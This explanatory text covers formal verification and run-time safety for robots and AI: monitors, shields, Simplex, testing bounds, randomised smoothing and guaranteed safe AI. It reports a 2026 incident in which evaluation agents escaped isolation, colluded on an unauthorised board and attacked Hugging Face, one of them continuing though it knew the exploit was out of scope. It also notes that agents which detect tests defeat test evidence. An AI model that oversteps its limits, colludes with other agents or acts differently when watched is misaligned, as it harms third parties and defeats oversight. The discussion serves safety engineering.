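After a seller takes a customer's money, a run-time monitor can block every action by the seller except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. For example, a rule might require every parcel to reach the loading bay within 600 seconds. Stopping the robot after 599 seconds does not prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program does prevent a violation, although the parcel never arrives.

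The monitor must also observe every relevant action, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A two-state automaton can check this, but only if its designers have found every way the program can send a message. seL4 guarantees isolation between programs, which helps protect the monitor.

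*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that a check before the program starts can enforce exactly the decidable properties. Monitors can enforce more, but only properties whose violations a search can confirm, such as the ban on listed actions. The paper also shows that monitors cannot enforce all properties of this kind, contrary to what earlier work had concluded, because a monitor may detect a violation too late or have no permitted way to respond.

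They also show that rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some properties that no monitor can. Suppose a program must behave as if a secret file did not exist. No search can reliably confirm that a program breaks this rule, but an administrator can alter the program so that every directory listing it requests leaves the file out. A program that already ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program now complies. Similarly, designers can stop a controller from behaving differently when observed by disconnecting its "observed" input. This doesn't work for a language model, which has no such input.

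### Acting in time

A monitor therefore works only under two conditions. It must intervene while the violation is still avoidable, and a safe fallback must exist.

An alarm at the moment of contact comes too late for the braking robot. Travelling at 2 m/s and decelerating at 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop. If the monitor applies the brakes 1 m from the person, the robot still hits them at about 1.4 m/s. The monitor has to act while v² ≤ 2ad holds, with enough room to cover the delay between sensor readings. Braking is then a safe fallback if the brakes work. A drone has no fallback this simple, because it falls if the monitor switches off its motors.

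The moment at which a monitor must intervene is sometimes undecidable. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor can detect this, but by then both programs have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program declares that it has finished, whether that program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

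### Shielding

Stopping a robot for good at its first unsafe command is rarely practical. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, instead replace or forbid individual actions. They developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their shield keeps the program safe during training as well as afterwards. Engineers construct it as follows:

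1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, and write a simplified model of the surroundings that allows everything they might do.
2. Combine the two into a game in which the surroundings choose what happens and the system responds with an action.
3. Delete every state that breaks the rule. Then delete every state in which the surroundings can leave the system without an action that avoids the deleted states. Repeat this until nothing more disappears.
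4. While the system runs, block every action that could lead to a deleted state.

The third step makes the shield act in time. It also ensures that a fallback exists, because every remaining state has at least one allowed action for whatever the environment does.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds, so opening the valve can add up to 6 litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

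Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation whatever the system did. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacement also works for a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. A shield used during training has to stay on afterward, because a learner that never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action may keep choosing it.

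In tests, computing the shield took 2 seconds for a grid world with 9 × 9 cells and 0.6 seconds for one with 15 × 9. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded learners did at least as well at their tasks as the unshielded ones, and often learned faster.

### The size of the model

Solving the game takes time roughly proportional to the number of transitions. The warehouse robot has five actions and 160,000 combinations of positions, so the shield has to classify only 800,000 pairs. With three people on 10,000 cells, there are 5 × 10¹⁶ pairs, so designers have to leave everything that does not affect safety out of the model.

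Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers have rarely used shields in practice. They maintain Tempest, which is to their knowledge the only available tool that computes shields for environments with random outcomes. Tempest lists states one by one, which limits it to small models. A shield can avoid a full model by looking only a few steps ahead. In 2021 Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Exploring the game's next states to a limited depth made the agents safer overall, but such a search misses any danger that becomes unavoidable before it comes within the search depth.

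Partial observation makes shields harder to compute, because the underlying problem is then EXPTIME-complete. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* nevertheless computes them with satisfiability solvers, which scale well in experiments. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into parts that computers can process in parallel.

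### Shields that allow some risk

If outcomes are random, requiring zero risk may leave the system with no allowed actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced shields that keep the system safe with high probability. The tool Tempest calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If no action is below it, the shield allows the least risky ones.

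Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents had few accidents, while the unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava. In another grid, the agent must reach its goal without being caught by an opponent that patrols a fixed route. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to do so.

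A threshold above zero limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk over many decisions. Suppose a shortcut carries a 1% risk of collision per use and the robot's normal route carries none. A threshold of 1% allows the shortcut every time, and after 100 uses the probability of at least one collision is 63%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a budget for the probability of a violation. If the robot starts with a budget of 1%, taking the shortcut once uses all of it, and the robot must take the normal route from then on. The total probability of a collision stays at or below 1%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a similarly strict guarantee if the probabilities relevant to safety are known, but warns that the method's larger set of states and actions may slow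 learning.

Engineers usually don't know these probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples, compute a range for each that very probably contains the true value, and build the shield for the worst values in the ranges. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence. In their experiments, shields built from a single best estimate of each probability sometimes failed to keep the system safe. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and Galesloot (2026) update the estimates and the shield while the agent is learning. They assume that the designers know which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is.

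### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. It has three parts: an unverified complex controller, a simple controller with a safety proof, and a switch that chooses between them. The complex controller runs as long as the simple one could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next opportunity.

For the braking robot, a neural network could plan the route while the simple controller only brakes. Before each half-second cycle, the switch checks whether the robot could still stop in time if the network kept control until the next reading. The proof needs to cover the switch and the braking controller but not the network.

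A shield keeps the system in states from which at least one strategy, such as swerving around a person, can keep it safe. Simplex allows only the states from which one particular simple controller can do so. It may therefore intervene earlier than necessary, which makes the robot less useful. Its advantage is that engineers need an invariant for the simple controller instead of a list of states. Such an invariant is usually much easier to find than one for the complex controller.

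### Bounding the failure rate by testing

Testing cannot show that a system never fails, but it can show that failures are probably rare. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If n runs have all succeeded, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this result would have had a probability of only 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
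3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who simulates 1,000 shifts without a collision can therefore claim a collision rate of at most about 0.3% per shift. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million collision-free shifts, which is more than 2,700 years of driving at eight hours per shift. A simulator that takes one second per shift could run them in 50 minutes on 1,000 processors, but the bound would then apply only to the simulated robot.

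The 95% describes the method's reliability, because if the true failure rate is above 3/n, there is at most a 5% chance that all n runs succeed and the tester makes a false claim. Raising the confidence to 99.9% raises the bound only to 6.9/n. One failure among the n runs raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

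The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the system, and no proof method in the previous sections scales this well. Three million runs are enough both for a controller with 20 bits of memory and for an agent built on the largest language model, provided that each run ends and a judge can recognise a failure.

### When the bound does not apply

The bound holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the runs, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one sensor reading in a billion causes a collision, three million randomly chosen readings have a 99.7% chance of missing every such reading. An attacker who finds one and can reproduce it can cause a collision every time. The limit on finite evidence comes from the same gap between the average and the worst case.

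Even without an attacker, the bound can become invalid if conditions change. Suppose people run in only one shift in a million at the test site. Three million shifts then include about three with running, too few to learn much about how the robot handles it. In a warehouse where people run every day, the collision rate could be far higher. If the new conditions make no situation more than k times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. With k = 100, a bound of one in a million becomes one in ten thousand. No such k exists if the new conditions include situations that never arose at the test site.

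An AI agent that can distinguish tests from real use creates a similar problem, because its test runs are not a sample of its behaviour in use.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain a guarantee that holds against an attacker, though only near one input. To classify a picture, a program makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the network on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class the network gives most often.

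Let p be the probability of that class, and suppose it is greater than ½. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the picture smaller than

r = σ × z(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. z(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, z(p) is 2.33 and r is 1.16.

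The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and changing the picture shifts the cloud. The worst case is a network whose boundary between classes is a plane at right angles to the shift. If a share p of the cloud lies on one side of the plane, the centre of the cloud is σ × z(p) from the plane. Any smaller shift leaves the centre, and therefore more than half of the cloud, on the same side. With any other boundary, the most frequent class keeps at least as much probability after the same shift.

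Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates a lower bound from the samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, 1 − p is at most 6.9/100,000 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A million copies would increase the radius only to about 4.3σ. The attacker cannot invalidate the bound by changing the distribution, because the program adds the noise.

The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks far too large for most exact verifiers. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5 with pixel values between 0 and 1. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius by using a second network to remove the noise before classification. The two networks together had several hundred million parameters.

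A radius of 0.5 is small. It allows one pixel value to change by half its range, but if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical input, each can change by only about a third of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. Rain or a slight turn of the camera changes a picture far more. Adding more noise increases the radius but makes the network less accurate.

The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network alone, so every certified answer requires repeated runs of the network. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, certifying each one with 100,000 copies would take five million runs per second.

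## The specification and the model of the world

A smoothed classifier can provably give the same answer for every picture close to a given one and still mistake a crouching person for a sack. To prove that it never makes this mistake, an engineer would first have to define which pictures show a person.

The warehouse robot's requirement avoided the problem because it referred to coordinates. "No person is in this cell" means that two pairs of whole numbers differ, which a program can check. A camera might produce 150,528 pixel values, and nobody has a definition that separates every possible image with a person in the cell from every one without. People would disagree about a boot behind a crate, a mannequin or a reflection in a window. A program that decided these cases would be another image classifier with its own errors, and a proof that used it as the specification would show only that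 two classifiers agree.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends Seshia and colleagues' approach of specifying the whole system even if one component has no specification. For the braking robot, the requirement is that its distance from a person never reaches zero. The proof then needs an assumption about the camera software, for example that it detects every person within 4 m and reports the distance to within 20 cm. At 2 m/s with a reading every half second, the robot needs 3 m to stop, so a controller that brakes whenever the reported distance is below 3.2 m is safe if the assumption holds.

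Nobody can prove the assumption, but testers can estimate how often it fails. If it holds throughout 3,000 independent encounters with people, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1% per encounter. Since the proof rules out collisions whenever the assumption holds, the same bound applies to collisions, as long as encounters in deployment resemble those in the tests.

### Requirements that miss their purpose

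Engineers often replace a concept they cannot define with something they can measure. Suppose the warehouse gives its staff radio badges, and the specification requires the robot to stay at least a metre from every badge it detects. This works as long as the route planner doesn't consider badges when choosing routes. A planner that searches hard for faster routes may learn to prefer aisles where shelves block the radio signal, because the rule never slows it down there. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning.

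They also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by exceeding it. "Stay at least a metre away" meets this condition, while "stay as far away as possible" may not.

Some requirements have no obvious measurable substitute. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and how. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

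Learning the requirement from people's choices has a different problem, because the same choices can fit many requirements. The warehouse owner who prefers a three-step detour to passing close to a person might assign that encounter a penalty of 4 or of 10. If the only detour takes five extra steps, it is worth taking with a penalty of 10 but not with a penalty of 4. Watching the owner repeatedly choose the three-step detour would not show which penalty is right.

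### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an approach "guaranteed safe AI" if it combines a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

The warehouse proof is a small instance. The proposal goes further in asking for world models that cover people, economies or human bodies, and for specifications that express what society considers an acceptable risk. It grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

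| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
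| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests that use the system's internal states to find failures | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong if it reaches level 8 or higher. At level 8, a tester knows how much of the state space remains unchecked after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure.

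The three-sentence proof about the warehouse robot reaches level 10, but its specification is only at level 3. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low one on another, because even a perfect proof of the wrong property does not show that the robot is safe. Reaching the highest level for world models does not guarantee safety either. The property "The robot never enters a cell that its own sensors report as occupied" holds in every possible world if the program runs correctly, but the robot could still hit the person behind the crate, whom its sensors cannot detect.

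The world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A system that is safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = one in a million and 50 steps a second, this bound falls to about 84% after an hour and 24% after an eight-hour shift. The actual probability of safety may be higher, because most model errors cause no accident, but the guarantee weakens quickly over time.

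### Proof as the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only path to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof of compliance. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design and release a virus. Proof requirements would stop the group at several points, because the chips would not run an uncertified design program, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a safety proof.

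Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove much about neural networks directly. Instead, they propose that AI systems discover useful algorithms and that other tools turn these into ordinary code with a proof. They concede that an AI system may need to be as capable as an AGI before it can explain its own knowledge in this form, which could be too late. They also expected that AI would soon automate the proofs, and the recent work on compilers and operating systems supports this prediction.

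The argument that no other path exists starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a theory's axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful AGI may find.

For a finite machine in a fully specified environment, a safety property that has no proof is false, but the proof of a true property may be too long for anyone to write down. If the axioms specify the environment only in part, an unprovable property fails in some environment that fits them, but that environment may not be the real one. The cautious verifier that assumed people could move two cells per step found no proof for a warehouse robot that was in fact safe. The lack of a proof is therefore a reason for caution but not evidence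 of an exploitable flaw.

A proof shows only that something is impossible in a model of the system. Tegmark and Omohundro write that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row of cells very rapidly can flip bits in the next row, and a proof about the program applies only if this does not happen. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware and having devices erase their cryptographic keys when sensors detect tampering. They list proving that sensors detect every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem.

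### ARIA's programme

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's original aim, in its thesis of early 2024, was to show that frontier AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put the programme's budget at £59 million and described nine teams working on applications. One Oxford team wanted to use reinforcement learning to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted reinforcement learning because it lacked safety guarantees.

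The programme changed direction in late 2025. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities that the approach needs, but it cancelled this part shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025) on 28 November, Dalrymple said that he would probably not have selected any team, and that he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now focuses on a broader set of mathematical tools and on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser.

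The method suits cybersecurity better than the power grid because much of the world model can consist of software, whose rules people wrote down. The change therefore leaves open whether it works for physical systems, where critics expect the method to fail.

### How much of the physical world a model can cover

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who objects that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified the design of its landing computer but had no proof that a transistor would not fail or that the rover would land safely.

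His objection is strongest for biology. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never produce a sequence that could harm people, the verifier would need a model of what an unfamiliar virus does in a human body, possibly over years. In 2022 a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an unusually small genome. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

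Even perfect knowledge of the laws of nature would not be enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on the body's initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and propose inferring the initial conditions from data, with suitable caution. Dickson thinks such data cannot be obtained for most serious threats from AI.

*In response to critiques* argues that an over-approximation of the world is enough. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 12 or 49, and a proof that uses it does not need exact starting conditions. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe controller if they diverge. If developers cannot get long-term guarantees, they can verify the system for a short period and shut it down when the period ends unless a new proof is ready.

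This reply works for the braking robot. Pedestrians do not move at 20 m/s, which can be known without simulating their brains, and a robot that allows for fast runners can still deliver parcels. The reply works less well for the unfamiliar virus, because the only limits biologists could defend would be so wide that the synthesiser would have to reject nearly every new sequence. Monitoring and short horizons do not help either, because the harm appears long after the synthesiser has finished.

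A narrower property is still worth proving, such as that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. Checking this requires only comparing text, with no model of the body. It would not stop a new virus, but it would prevent anyone from using the machine to make the listed pathogens.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then accurate models of the world must be possible, since the system needs one. This inference seems hasty. The system only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan, and the system's knowledge may be in a form that nobody can audit.

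### Certificates from scarce data

Robots usually learn in a simulator, and engineers then have only a few measurements from the real machine. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, ask what a verifier can conclude from such measurements about a fixed sequence of commands. They prove that no deterministic verifier can have all three of these properties if the plan passes through conditions that nobody has measured:

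- It is sound for every real system that fits the data.
- It confines the robot's path to a region of finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the simulator's error away from the measurements.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a straight track. In the simulator, the command "forward" moves it exactly 1 m. Engineers test the command on the real floor from starting positions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 m, and the robot moves 1 m each time, as the simulator predicted. They plan to give the command once, starting at 5 m, with a shelf at 6.5 m.

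Two floors can be identical at the four tested places but differ at 5 m, so that a robot starting there slides *a* metres too far on one and stops *a* metres short on the other. The test results are the same, so the verifier must give the same answer for both floors. To be sound, that answer must include both 6 + *a* and 6 − *a*, so the region must be at least 2*a* wide. Since nothing limits *a*, no finite region is wide enough, and the verifier must either refuse to certify the plan or give a useless answer.

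The verifier can certify the plan if it is given an assumption about the floor. Suppose the simulator's error changes by at most 10 cm per metre of track. The nearest test, at 3 m, showed no error, so the error at 5 m is at most 20 cm. The robot therefore stops between 5.8 and 6.2 m, short of the shelf.

If there is oil on the floor at 5 m and the robot slides 80 cm too far, it hits the shelf despite the certificate. The four tests are consistent with the assumption. A fifth test at 5 m would refute it, but no finite number of tests can confirm it for the whole track. The assumption needs other support, such as known physical limits on friction.

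Huang and colleagues built ForeReach, a verifier that requires such an assumption as input. They compared it with a common method that fits one error bound to all the data and applies that bound everywhere. For a simple simulated vehicle on routes without nearby measurements, the common method certified every plan, and half of those plans led into an obstacle. ForeReach certified none of the plans. On routes with measurements nearby, it certified 99.8% of the safe plans.

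Adding measurements only from familiar routes made the common method worse on unmeasured ones. In a more detailed vehicle model, the region it computed contained 42% of the real paths on unmeasured routes with 25 measurements, but under 5% with 400. The extra measurements reduced the method's estimated uncertainty without adding any information about those routes. ForeReach certified 69.5% of the safe plans from a learned policy with 400 measurements, and 97.1% when the same number of measurements came from the places the policy visits.

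They also gave ForeReach a false assumption about how fast the error could change. The real error changed about 32 times as fast as the assumed limit, yet the measurements were consistent with the assumption, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle. A certificate of this kind should therefore state the assumption and the reason for believing it.

### Targets that people dispute or change

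Engineers can agree on what counts as a collision, but Gerrit Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment has no such fixed target. People disagree about values, and even a narrow aim like removing bias from a language model requires contested choices. One well-known method removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female", so someone had to decide which associations are stereotypes.

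Targets also change over time, and AI systems can contribute to the change. If people who talk to AI systems every day come to accept more independent behaviour from them, the systems have changed the standard by which people judge them. Facts can change too. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which may be harmless until someone discovers a pathogen that relies on a similar mechanism. He notes that the guarantees of Dalrymple and colleagues depend on the chosen specification and world model, and that assuming the model is accurate enough is a strong assumption in an open environment.

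Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the specification by collective deliberation. Großmann argues that a similar proposal moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but people already settle speed limits and building codes through such deliberation without sharing the same values.

His argument does not affect narrow requirements much. He accepts that well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and he mentions limiting an agent to approved actions as a target that people can state explicitly. He also notes that people tend to call any harmful outcome "misaligned" in hindsight. A written specification avoids this problem by defining in advance what counts as a violation. However, somebody has to revise the specification when circumstances change, and each revision needs a new proof.

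### Infrastructure and behaviour

Requirements on computer infrastructure are often narrow in this sense. One example is the rule that no machine in a test network can send data to the internet. A firewall typically passes or blocks a data packet based on two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol, which together take 104 bits. There are about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, but the firewall's rules sort them into far fewer groups, and a solver can treat each group as a whole. The verifier then searches for a path from the test network to the internet, much as it searches for a collision. Amazon uses solvers in a similar way to check whether its customers' permission settings make stored data public.

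| | Network paths and permissions | A model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Example | No test machine can reach the internet | The agent stays within the intended scope of its task |
| Definition of a violation | A path in the configuration | A judgement about what someone intended |
| World model | Machines, connections and rules | Everything that affects the agent or that it can affect |
| After a new version of the model | The proof still holds | Someone has to verify the new version |

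These proofs have gaps as well. A proof that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials does not rule out a thief with a stolen password, though Tegmark and Omohundro call this requirement quite easy to specify. A network proof also assumes that each machine does only what its description allows. If the test machines are allowed to contact a server that stores software packages, and a flaw lets them run their own programs on it, they can reach whatever that server can reach.

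In July 2026, agents escaped from such an environment during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Großmann quotes one agent that called the exploit "outside intended scope" but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

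Isolation failed both between the agents and between the test environment and the outside world. Either nobody had formally verified it, or the proof used a model that omitted the routes the agents used. Both kinds of isolation are infrastructure requirements, so a verifier can check them without a definition of alignment. The agent's message suggests that a better description of its scope would not have been enough, since the agent recognised the limit and went on. A barrier works regardless of what the agent decides, provided that the model includes every channel through which data can pass, such as shared storage.

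### What regulators accept

Aviation authorities already accept proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. These proofs start from written requirements, and developers can trace each part of the code back to them. Developers can't trace the individual weights of a neural network to requirements in this way.

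For learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a process called learning assurance, which covers the data, the training and the tests of the finished model. Its 2024 guidance treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence, for example to prove that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. Under learning assurance, a proof about a network can support an application for approval, but the developer must still show that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

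Road regulators rely more on tests and experience. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, an audit of its safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in use. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency collects crash reports under an order that it amended in June 2025. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a formal proof about a neural network.

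Manufacturers can use proofs about the rules that limit what a learned driving system may do, such as a minimum distance from the car in front. IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that such a safety model should include, such as how hard they might brake. It does not prescribe the values, so someone has to decide how hard the car in front might brake before anyone can prove that the distance is safe.
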